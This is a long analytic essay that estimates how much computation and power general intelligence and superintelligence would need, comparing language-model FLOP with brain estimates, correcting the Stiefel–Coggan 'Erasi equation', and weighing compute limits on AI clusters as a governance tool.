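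The problems in *TasteVal* came with a quick and reliable score, which most real research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of the problems, the ratings of two models fell by half or more, though with so few problems this could be chance. A proof checker also gives a definite result, so the models' most impressive successes may reflect skill at tasks a computer can grade. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models can still "struggle to plan a wedding" even if they can solve the hardest problems in mathematics.

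That would be a real limitation, but not the one Stiefel and Coggan had in mind. A system that writes proofs, software and research plans covers a good part of what people do at a desk, so "limited domain" no longer describes it well. That does not show that it can do nearly everything people can do.

### Coffee mugs and neon signs

The leading models still get questions wrong that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) put 544 such questions to 18 models. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question.

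This fall is less dramatic than it looks. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, gets four answers in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built the test from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so it concentrates on known weaknesses. The test is fair evidence that models are less reliable than their best work suggests, but it is a poor guide to how often they fail in general.

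Of the wrong answers, 73 per cent involved visual perception. Other tests show a similar weakness. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests intuitive judgements about pictures, 24 models failed 8,573 times on the first try. Errors of perception, such as misjudging a size or the direction something faces, accounted for 53 per cent of these failures, and errors of abstract reasoning for only 5 per cent. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models tried each of 2,876 items three times, and every model failed all three tries on 16 per cent of the items. That figure predates the results for GPT-6 Astra, which came first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested.

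Better training may do more to improve models' vision than more computation would. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning, which is extra computation, helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols. In the maze experiments, training only the vision module of a small model greatly improved its results without making the model any larger. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that loses a detail when it first takes in a picture can't recover it by reasoning in words for longer. A defender of the complexity requirement could still point out that Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computation on vision, and argue that models see badly because they do too little computation.

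### Computation per token

A language model writes one token at a time, and the computation this takes is easy to estimate. Many large models consist of separate parts and use only a few of them for any one token. The parameters in those parts are the active parameters. The model multiplies each one by an input and adds the product to a running total, so it performs about 2 FLOP per active parameter. DeepSeek R1, one of the models that failed the 30-by-30 mazes, has 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion. At 50 tokens a second, the sum is:

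2 × 37 × 10^9 = 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token

7.4 × 10^10 × 50 = 3.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s

This is about 270 times less than the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match the brain. It is also below 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of his range. At three tokens a second, roughly the pace of a fast typist, the model would use about 4,500 times less than 10^15 FLOP/s.

Size has not changed the result for open models since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model from January 2026, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token.

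Anthropic does not publish parameter counts, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for the version of Claude that worked on the Riemann hypothesis. But at 50 tokens a second, a single copy would need 10 trillion active parameters, 270 times as many as R1, to reach the brain's estimated 10^15 FLOP/s. If Claude has ten times as many as R1, a copy uses about 1/27 as much computation per second as the brain.

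Stiefel and Coggan mention that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called ChatGPT's computing costs "eye-watering". Those costs came from serving a very large number of people, so they do not show that one conversation takes much computation.

### What the sum leaves out

The figure of 2 FLOP per active parameter omits attention, the step in which a model compares its current state with the earlier tokens in the text to choose the next one. In R1's design, attention takes about 5 million FLOP for every earlier token. This adds little after a page of text. After 100,000 tokens, the length of a short novel, it adds 5 × 10^11 FLOP for each new token, nearly seven times the work done with the parameters. The model then needs about 2.9 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is about 1/35 of 10^15 and well inside Carlsmith's range. Later DeepSeek models avoid much of this work by attending to only some of the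 earlier tokens.

Memory is often a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. A computer running R1 has to keep all 671 billion parameters in memory, because the next token may need different ones. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes. To write 50 tokens a second for a single user, the computer would have to fetch the 37 gigabytes of parameters used for each token 50 times a second. Companies reduce the fetching per user by generating text for many users at once, so that one fetch serves several of them. R1 still has far fewer parameters than a brain has synapses. A brain has at least 10^14, or about 150 for each of R1's parameters.

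Models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning that the user never sees. This increases the computation per answer but not the computation per second, unless the answer has to arrive quickly. If a person can answer a question in ten seconds and a current model needs 100,000 tokens, the model would have to write 10,000 tokens a second to match the person's speed. That would take 7.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the parameters alone, which is about as much computation per second as a brain performs.

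On other work, a model probably uses less computation than a brain. Jaffe and Sherburn tested a version of Claude Opus 5.0 that could not rest between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It used H100 time about 1.4 times as efficiently as the ordinary version, although the difference was within the margin of error. For a model with R1's active parameters, writing 200,000 tokens would take 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP, excluding attention. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs that much computation in 15 seconds, and a human expert presumably thinks about the next experiment for longer than that.

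One copy may also not be enough. If Claude wrote all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, at perhaps ten tokens a line, a single copy at 50 tokens a second would have spent 39 days of the six weeks writing out the final version, leaving almost no time for reasoning, checking or failed attempts. So unless another program generated much of the text, Anthropic must have run many copies at once, or a much faster one. If each copy had as many parameters as R1, 270 copies would match the computation of a brain.

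Whether to add up the computation of all the copies depends on what counts as one system. Shiller imagines one model on one cluster of processors providing conversation for a hundred virtual friends, which he would count as a hundred minds. That seems right for separate conversations, each of which uses far less computation than a brain. Copies that divide up a single proof are more like a research team, so if we add up their computation, we should compare the total with many mathematicians' brains rather than one.

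### Training and a human lifetime

In training, the comparison with the brain usually comes out the other way. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s has done about 10^24 FLOP by the age of 30. Training a model takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, 2 to predict the token and 4 to work out how to adjust the parameters. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens:

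6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about three and a half lifetimes. The largest runs take far more. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025. Companies rarely publish such figures, and the leading runs of 2026 were probably larger still. The number of lifetimes depends heavily on the estimate of the brain:

| Training run | If a brain does 10^13 FLOP/s | If 10^15 | If 10^17 |
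|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 350 lifetimes | 3.5 lifetimes | 1/30 of a lifetime |
| Grok 4 | 53,000 lifetimes | 530 lifetimes | 5 lifetimes |

At the central estimate, R1 uses a small fraction of a brain's computation when it writes, though its training used more than a brain does in a lifetime. The complexity requirement concerns the computation used while writing. R1 clearly does not meet it, and a single copy of a much larger model probably does not either.

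Stiefel and Coggan could reasonably object that general intelligence includes learning, which people do while they work. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so anything new has to stay in its input text. If the model must be trained again to learn an unfamiliar job, perhaps that computation should count as part of its thinking. But training V3 on another billion tokens would take only about 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 62 hours of a brain's computation, and many jobs take a person longer than that to learn. Whether such retraining would make the model good at the job is a harder question, and it can't be answered by counting FLOPs.

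Models need so much training partly because they learn slowly. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 30 years without sleeping would read about 5 billion tokens, and DeepSeek used nearly 3,000 times as many in training. People also learn by looking and doing, so the real difference is smaller, but it probably still exists. One plausible explanation is that the brain works like a very large network trained on little data, while R1 is a smaller network trained on a great deal. If so, engineers have used more training to reduce the computation needed to run the model, as with the Hex programs.

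This suggests a weaker version of the complexity requirement, in which a machine needs brain-scale computation at some point in its history but not while it thinks. Current models are compatible with that version, but it would do little to support Stiefel and Coggan's energy argument. If the computation used to train V3 were divided among a million copies, each copy's share would be less than an hour of a brain's computation.

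### The dispute over general intelligence

R1's low figure counts against the complexity requirement only if systems of this kind are generally intelligent. In early 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in Nature that they are. They began with an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Johnson, in an article for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence they used:

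- Adequate conversation and basic literacy, the level of Turing's test. In March 2025 judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time.
- Expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields.
- Revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make.

They held that models had reached the first two tiers and that we don't require ordinary people to reach the third. The autumn's proofs are some evidence that models have reached the third too.

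Chen and colleagues also argue that several human traits are not necessary for intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, quotes their replies to critics. They grant that models do not set their own goals, but reply that neither did the Oracle of Delphi, which people consulted for answers. They also grant that models learn slowly, but argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a single year. They say the same of speed and efficiency, which an intelligent system may have but does not need.

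If they are right, systems that use much less computation than a brain already equal people, unless the models they mean are hundreds of times larger than R1 or need huge amounts of hidden reasoning for everyday tasks. Such systems would cast serious doubt on the requirement, and would be the kind of working example that Stiefel and Coggan refused to accept in advance.

Philosophers who commented on the Daily Nous post found gaps in the case. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss physical tasks as an anthropocentric concern. This is a good objection, and it bears directly on the amount of computation, because controlling a body in a changing environment leaves no time for 100,000 tokens of reasoning. A small system may fail at such tasks first. Building a footpath, Stiefel and Coggan's example, is still a better test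 than writing an essay about building one.

Tim Maudlin, like Block, objected that a lookup table could produce good output without any intelligence, and he too thinks the table's impossible size is beside the point. He adds that we credit other people with intelligence because we have reason to believe they work as we do, and we lack that reason for a machine that engineers built to produce human-sounding text. He is right that a system's origin is relevant evidence, but a table that cannot exist can't explain what language models do.

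In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues instead that we know how language models work because people designed them to predict tokens by statistical optimisation, and that this explains their behaviour without any appeal to understanding. The argument seems too strong. Knowing that a model predicts tokens does not tell us how it finds the next step of a proof, just as knowing that neurons exchange electrical signals does not tell us how a mathematician finds it. And if a complete account of the mechanism ruled out intelligence, a complete account of the brain would rule out human intelligence too.

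Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus rely more on evidence in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that benchmarks isolate narrow skills, that companies train models to do well on them, and that very different processes can produce the same output. In one study they cite, language models often rated the reliability of news sources as people did, but still gave confident ratings when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, while people withheld judgment. Kelly and colleagues' results on consistency fit this criticism.

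Quattrociocchi and colleagues also dismissed the mathematical results of early 2026 as fast recombination of existing techniques, citing the mathematician Terence Tao. According to Understanding AI, Tao said in March that proving the Riemann hypothesis would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Eight months later, Alpöge and Claude had proved it. Mathematicians can't yet tell how much of the proof is new, so Quattrociocchi and colleagues may turn out to be partly right about how Claude did it. But "isolated open problems" no longer describes what models can solve.

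None of these critics argues that models compute too little. If a model only imitates judgement, or if its known mechanism rules out understanding, a model with a thousand times as many parameters would have the same fault. Their arguments, if correct, would therefore remove a counterexample to the complexity requirement but would not support the requirement itself. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the same article, criticizes the question itself and complains that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same.

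The most systematic denial is *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026). Subhomoy Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, lists 23 structural properties that he thinks any general intelligence must have. He draws them from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and includes only those that at least two independent traditions support. One is symbol grounding, a connection between words and the things they stand for. AI researchers ask whether a model's tokens connect to anything except other tokens, anthropologists observe that people build concepts out of bodily experience, and a lawyer would add that someone whose words have no connection to the shared world cannot be a witness. Bakshi argues that progress on one property does not bring progress on the others, and that higher benchmark scores do not show that a model has them.

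If Bakshi is right, language models are not generally intelligent yet, and making them larger will not be enough. That would again give no support to the complexity requirement. He defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain "given sufficient time and information", so a system does not have to be fast to qualify.

Bakshi's own standard also makes it hard to set performance aside. He counts a property as necessary only if a system without it would fail at some substantial class of tasks. A model that succeeded at all those tasks would either have the property or show that it was unnecessary, so performance tests would settle the matter if they covered enough tasks. Bakshi accepts something like this, since he ends with five predictions and says what result would refute each one, which Stiefel and Coggan have not done for theirs.

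## How much a superintelligence would need

If general intelligence requires brain-scale computation, a superintelligence (a system much more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) should require even more. Stiefel and Coggan estimate that one would use from about 800 times to 6.5 trillion times as much power as the United States can generate. Their formula can give as little as 3 kilowatts, roughly what an electric kettle uses, if the machine is as efficient as current AI chips and the estimate of the brain's computation is lower. Most of the difference comes from their assumptions that the machine has to do all the work of a detailed brain simulation and that it has to match everyone on Earth at once.

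### The Erasi equation

Stiefel and Coggan call their formula the Erasi equation, short for "Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence":

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

- **E_brain** is the power a human brain uses, which they put at 12 watts.
- **f** is the number of times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same work. They use 2.7 × 10^13.
- **G** is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine must match. They use 8 billion, or 1 in a version they call much more optimistic.
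- **s** is the margin by which it must win. They use 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours.

Only f took much calculation. It comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to build a detailed computer model of a mouse brain:

1. A supercomputer drawing 270 kilowatts took more than eight hours to simulate one second in the life of 10 million neurons.
2. Stiefel and Coggan give a mouse brain ten times as many neurons as that, and a human brain a thousand times as many as a mouse. A simulation of a human brain would therefore draw 2.7 gigawatts.
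3. They conclude that a brain is about 9 × 10^8 times as energy-efficient as the computer.
4. The simulation ran about 30,000 times slower than a real brain, so they multiply by 30,000 and get 2.7 × 10^13.

The two versions of the equation are then:

12 W × 2.7 × 10^13 × 8 × 10^9 × 3 ≈ 7.8 × 10^24 W

12 W × 2.7 × 10^13 × 1 × 3 ≈ 9.7 × 10^14 W

The United States could generate about 1.2 × 10^12 watts of electricity in 2022. The larger result is about 2 per cent of the Sun's output, and the smaller is nearly 50 times the power that humanity gets from all sources. Stiefel and Coggan conclude that no superintelligence will emerge without radical advances in engineering. They compare their equation to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of technological civilisations in the galaxy, and invite readers to try other values.

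### Checking the arithmetic

Step 3 divides 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts and gets 9 × 10^8. The correct answer is 2.25 × 10^8, so both results are four times too high. The corrected figures are 1.9 × 10^24 and 2.4 × 10^14 watts. The smaller is still 200 times US capacity, so the conclusion holds if the rest of the argument is right.

The brain's 12 watts have no effect on the answer. Stiefel and Coggan divide the simulation's power by the brain's to get f, and then multiply by the brain's power again, so the brain's power cancels out. The result is the power of a human-sized simulation running in real time, 8.1 × 10^13 watts, multiplied by G and s. They argue that brains are even more efficient than their figures suggest, for example because some of the 12 watts goes to upkeep rather than computation. That may be true, but it would raise f and lower E_brain by the same factor.

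The thousandfold reduction they allow for leaving out biological detail would also nearly solve the problem in the one-person version. A thousandth of their published figure is 0.97 × 10^12 watts, which is less than US capacity, and a thousandth of the corrected figure is a fifth of US capacity. These results are hard to reconcile with their claim that, under any reasonable assumptions, the power needed is orders of magnitude more than a large industrial country can supply.

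The supercomputer was not very efficient either. It performed about 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule. Frontier, which Stiefel and Coggan mention in the same paper, performs 8 × 10^10, or 15 times as many.

Their inputs also imply a figure for the brain's own computation. They say that a human-sized simulation running 30,000 times slower than a real brain would need 1.46 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so one that kept up would need 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP/s. That is 440 million times the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough, and about 60 times the Landauer limit for an ordinary computer running on 20 watts. A brain uses 20 watts or less, so it can't be performing that many operations of the kind a computer performs.

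### The price of imitation

The figure of 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP/s is the computation needed to simulate a brain in great detail. As with the simulated 6502 chip, a simulation can take far more computation than the original does, and how much more depends on how exact it has to be. The Super Nintendo, a game console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer wrote an emulator, a program that imitates another computer, to reproduce the console exactly, and he struggled to make it run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which has a thousand times the clock speed. Less exact emulators had already run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Someone who based an estimate on the exact emulator would have overestimated the clock speed needed to run the games about a hundredfold.

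Brain simulations vary in the same way. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports that the C2 simulator ran 16 million neurons, more than the 10 million in the Blue Brain example, and took 33.6 seconds for each simulated second. The Blue Brain simulation was nearly 900 times slower, presumably because it modelled each cell in much more detail. Japan's K computer simulated 6 billion simple neurons and took 322 seconds per simulated second. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a later model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, on 14,012 graphics processors. If each processor and its share of the other equipment drew a kilowatt, the total would be 14 megawatts, about 190 times less than Stiefel and Coggan's 2.7 gigawatts before correcting for speed.

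None of these simulations can do what an animal's brain does, so they do not show how much detail a working model could omit. Stiefel and Coggan call their estimate a lower bound because the Blue Brain simulation left out learning and many processes inside cells. It may well be a lower bound on the computation needed to copy a brain completely, but a superintelligence does not have to be such a copy.

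In *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, Winfield conjectures that a non-trivial simulation of a complex system always uses more energy than the system itself. He estimates that simulating the nervous system of a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons, takes about 9 joules an hour, roughly 2,000 times what the living worm uses. If the conjecture is right, a brain simulation will always use more energy than thinking requires.

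Winfield also estimates that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used 50,000 times as much energy as Lee did. This is probably too high, since Lee's body used about 100 watts, and 50,000 times that is 5 megawatts. In any case, AlphaGo did not simulate Lee's brain, so its energy use reflected an early and inefficient method. The following year its successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat that version 100 games to none while running on a single machine with four specialised chips.

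### The equation with different values

To rerun the equation without a brain simulation, replace the first two terms with the brain's computation C, in FLOP/s, divided by the number of FLOP that a chip performs per joule, η:

E_ASI = (C / η) × G × s

Sharma uses 10^12 FLOP per joule for AI hardware in 2026, or 10^15 FLOP/s per kilowatt. Manufacturers advertise much higher figures, such as 2.5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule for NVIDIA's Rubin processor. Sharma's lower figure allows for cooling, moving data and the time chips spend waiting.

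At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, a machine would need a kilowatt to match one brain's computation. A machine with three times that computation would need 3 kilowatts, and one with three times the computation of 8 billion brains would need 24 terawatts.

| Assumptions | One person, margin of 3 | 8 billion people, margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stiefel and Coggan, as published | 970 terawatts | 7.8 × 10^24 W |
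| With the division corrected | 240 terawatts | 1.9 × 10^24 W |
| Same computation on 2026 AI hardware | 1.3 terawatts | 1.1 × 10^22 W |
| Brain at 10^17 FLOP/s | 300 kilowatts | 2,400 terawatts |
| Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | 3 kilowatts | 24 terawatts |
| Brain at 10^13 FLOP/s | 30 watts | 0.24 terawatts |

The last three rows cover Carlsmith's range. In the middle row, matching everybody would take 24 terawatts, which is still out of reach. That is 20 times US generating capacity and somewhat more than the 20 terawatts humanity uses for everything. At Rubin's advertised efficiency, matching everybody would take just under 1 terawatt, but no real system sustains that efficiency all the time.

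The assumed number of people affects the result most, since changing it from 8 billion to one divides the result by 8 billion. Using 10^15 FLOP/s for a brain instead of 4.4 × 10^23 divides it by 440 million. Newer chips account for a factor of about 185, though some of that comes from less precise arithmetic, which might not be accurate enough for a detailed simulation. The margin of three has much less effect than any of these.

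### Eight billion people or one

Stiefel and Coggan multiply by 8 billion, the whole human population, because people achieve most things in groups and a superintelligence would have to compete with what humanity can do together. They admit that ten people do not produce ten times the output of one, and use the multiplication only as a rough estimate.

This estimate seems far too high. At any moment a large share of those 8 billion people are asleep, and most of the rest are driving, cooking or doing other things that a superintelligence would not have to do at the same time. Many of them also know the same things. In some tasks extra people add very little. In 1999, for example, Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet.

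Groups do much better when they can divide the work, as scientists do. A machine that had to outdo all the world's researchers at once, perhaps 10 million people, would need 30 gigawatts on the same assumptions as the 3-kilowatt figure. That is a lot of power, but about a thousandth of the power needed to match everybody.

The chimpanzee comparison also supports scaling up from one human brain better than from 8 billion. Stiefel and Coggan take the factor of three from the sizes of individual brains. If a brain three times as large is enough to put people so far ahead of chimpanzees, the natural equivalent for a machine is three times one human brain. A defender of the 8 billion figure could answer that a person who grew up alone would not be far ahead of a chimpanzee, because our advantage depends on knowledge that billions of people built up. That is a good point about where human ability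 comes from, but a machine can learn most of that knowledge from text without running the brains of everyone who contributed to it.

Something like the larger number makes sense only for a machine in open conflict with all of humanity, which would face very many people working against it in different places. Even then, it would have to beat their plans rather than match their total brainpower, and the amount of computation it needed would depend on how well they coordinated.

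### The data centres of 2026

Companies already build computers that draw far more than 3 kilowatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every year since 2019. The largest drew 13 megawatts in January 2019. By March 2025, the largest was xAI's Colossus, which drew an estimated 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 American households. If the trend continued, the leading system reached about 1 gigawatt in late 2026. Sharma uses 1.2 gigawatts as the power draw of a single large site.

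A site of that size could run 400,000 machines, each drawing 3 kilowatts and doing three times a brain's computation. Matching 8 billion people, with one machine for each person, would take 20,000 such sites. Using Stiefel and Coggan's corrected figure, a single machine that had to outdo only one person would take 200,000 sites.

The world's data centres used about 47 gigawatts on average in 2024, mostly for work other than AI. The International Energy Agency expects this to rise to around 110 gigawatts by 2030. The Stargate project, a venture of OpenAI and its partners, aims for 10 gigawatts by 2029. The industry as a whole could therefore supply the 30 gigawatts needed for 10 million researchers, but no single site could.

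These figures cover running a system, but developing one also takes energy. Winfield estimates that producing human-level AI by artificial evolution would take 100,000 exajoules, or about 200 years of humanity's energy use. He allows 10^17 joules to simulate and test each candidate, then multiplies by a million to account for the number of candidates, generations and failed attempts. But developers do not use this method. Sharma estimates that one of the largest training runs of 2026 takes about 3 × 10^14 joules, 300 million times less. If training of that kind can lead to superintelligence, the energy needed to evolve one does not matter.

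### From ten terawatts to a home computer

The physicist Lawrence Krauss estimated that a computer would need more than 10 terawatts to match one human mind. He assumed that computers are 10^12 times less efficient than a brain. Closing that gap would take 40 doublings in efficiency, or about 120 years at Krauss's rate of one doubling every three years.

In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg notes that efficiency had been doubling about every 1.6 years, which would shorten the wait to 63 years. His main objection is to the starting figure. He could not tell what model of the brain Krauss had used, and he notes that anyone who assumes a number of operations and then calculates the energy they need can get any answer they want. At the average efficiency of computers at the time, 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10^20 operations per second, or 10^22 with better processors. Running at those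 speeds on 2026 hardware would take roughly 400 megawatts and 10 gigawatts. So even if Krauss was right about the brain, a single very large site might now be enough.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks the need is tiny by comparison. In 2023 he gave a 75 per cent chance that one gaming PC could run a system as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed, once researchers had spent a few years making it efficient. The PC he had in mind contains an RTX 4090 graphics card, which performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. He starts from Carlsmith's method but prefers the low end of it:

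- He counts 10^13 to 10^14 spikes through synapses per second and allows one FLOP for each.
- He thinks that programmers who understood the brain's methods could use perhaps a hundredth of the computation that imitating its neurons takes. He admits that he gives no justification for this number.
- He estimated at first that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information. The card can read that much a hundred times a second.

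Memory is the weak point. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who runs a marketplace for computing power, expects training such a system to take about a thousand graphics processors, because of their limited memory rather than their speed. A program that stored one byte for each of 10^14 synapses and read them all once a second would need a hundred times the RTX 4090's memory bandwidth. Byrnes replies that most synapses do not hold separate pieces of knowledge. For example, the visual cortex probably has to learn to detect edges separately for each small part of the visual field, while a program can store the method once. This is plausible, but Byrnes later conceded that 100 gigabytes might be a better estimate, which is more than the card's 24 gigabytes of memory.

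Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, would not be surprised if humans could eventually run general intelligence on a home computer from 1995. He thinks a superintelligence could probably do it on a 286, a chip from 1982. Critics have pointed out that the 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory and is too slow to perform even a few operations on every pixel of a live video. Yudkowsky has not published a detailed argument for either claim.

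| Estimate | Operations per second for one human-level system | Power on 2026 AI hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by Stiefel and Coggan | 4.4 × 10^23 | 440 gigawatts |
| Implied by Krauss | 4 × 10^20 to 10^22 | 400 megawatts to 10 gigawatts |
| Sharma | 10^16 | 10 kilowatts |
| Carlsmith | 10^15 | 1 kilowatt |
| Byrnes | 10^14 or less | 100 watts or less |
| Yudkowsky's 1995 home computer | roughly 10^8 | 0.0001 watts |

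Yudkowsky also said the brain uses about a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires. Cannell disputes this. He argues that a synapse does something like a multiplication, which takes far more energy than flipping a switch, and that sending signals along wires also takes energy. In his view, the brain is close to the limit of energy efficiency for conventional computing. He also thinks a system's intelligence depends mainly on how much computation goes into training it. He therefore doubts that a new AI could quickly redesign itself to be thousands or millions of times more efficient.

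If Cannell is right, a sudden explosion of intelligence on existing hardware is less likely, but superintelligence could still arrive, and he expects that it eventually will. A machine can fill a factory because it doesn't have to fit inside a skull or run on food, as a brain does. Byrnes points out that a computer using a thousand times as much power as a brain would cost about $2 an hour in electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Most employers would be willing to pay that for a brilliant worker.

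A brain that uses little energy per operation may still perform far more operations than thinking needs, an objection that also applies to the argument from evolution. In Cannell's favour, nobody has built a broadly capable system that comes anywhere near running on a 1995 computer.

n Cannell's favour, nobody has built a broadly capable system that comes anywhere near to running on a computer from 1995.

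### Does more intelligence get too expensive?

The Erasi equation assumes that a machine three times as intelligent takes three times as much power. Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, argued that the difficulty rises much faster. Hertling (2014) wrote a friendly rebuttal, *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, in which he, too, compared the question to the Drake equation because nobody knows the probabilities precisely enough.

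In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Branwen quotes and answers an argument by Naam about an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it. Naam says that if designing a mind of intelligence N takes effort proportional to N², this AI could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Twice the team's ability is enough to design a mind √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the team, and 1.41 is about 70 per cent of 2. But this assumes that the team could only have built a mind equal to itself, when in the example it has just built one twice as intelligent.

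Naam's second post starts from a better assumption, that a mind of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2. If each generation spends the same time on the task and difficulty grows as N², the next mind always has intelligence

N_next = 2√N

The sequence runs 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, approaching 4. Growth levels off, as Naam says, but at four times the ability of the people who started it, which is more than the threefold margin that Stiefel and Coggan require. Even if difficulty grows exponentially, as e^N, the limit is about 3.1. These units measure skill at AI research, not computation, so the comparison is loose, but diminishing returns do not rule out a superintelligence.

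Branwen adds that an AI would never have to settle for a worse successor, because it could copy itself. It could also use more computers, whereas Naam assumes fixed hardware. Small advantages also add up. For example, a chess program that wins 94 per cent of its games against the best human player would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

More recent writers leave open whether progress would speed up or slow down. *the ai explosion might never happen* quotes an analysis in which better software lets the same chips do more research, which in turn improves the software. If the returns to research are above a certain threshold, each doubling comes sooner than the last, even with no new chips, but if they are below it, each doubling takes longer and progress fizzles out. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also considers both outcomes, and warns that faster progress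 in AI could outpace safety research and society's response.

Electricity would become the obstacle to superintelligence only if the computation needed rose very steeply with capability. Suppose that being far more capable than any person took a thousand times a brain's computation instead of three times. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, even that would take only 1 megawatt, a third of one per cent of what Colossus used in early 2025.

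### Where to set a limit

Governments that want to prevent or delay superintelligence could limit the size of computing clusters, which are expensive and hard to hide. Such a limit works only if a superintelligence needs a large cluster. According to *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, a single Commodore 64, a home computer from the 1980s, is almost certainly safe, while the ten largest supercomputers could almost certainly run a very powerful system. The safe limit could lie anywhere in the enormous range between them.

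Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a very low limit on unmonitored computing power in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Since nobody knows how much would be fatal, they suggest that no one should have more than the equivalent of eight of the most advanced graphics processors of 2024 without international monitoring. An H100, a leading processor of that time, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, so eight perform about 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

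How well a limit on clusters would work depends on how much computation a mind needs. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, a cluster just within the limit has enough computation for eight human brains, or for two machines if each is allowed three times as much as a brain. If Byrnes is right, a single gaming PC is enough, and no limit on clusters could stop people from running such a system. If Krauss was right, the limit is tens of thousands of times stricter than it needs to be, and inspectors would only have to watch sites that draw hundreds of megawatts.

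The limit would do more to stop people from training a system than from running one. Training DeepSeek V3 would take eight H100s 13 years at full speed. But once somebody has trained a dangerous model, others could copy it and run it on much less hardware than training required, so the limit's effectiveness would also depend on keeping the model's parameters secret. The safe threshold would also keep falling as systems need less computation.

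California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models that take more than 10^26 FLOP to train. It requires them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not cap the size of a model or a cluster. Training DeepSeek V3 took about a thirtieth of the law's threshold.

A regulator who relied on the Erasi equation would see no need for any of these rules, because the equation implies that every existing data centre is far too small to run a superintelligence. Sandberg warned in 2016 that the limits energy estimates place on AI are too loose to be reassuring.
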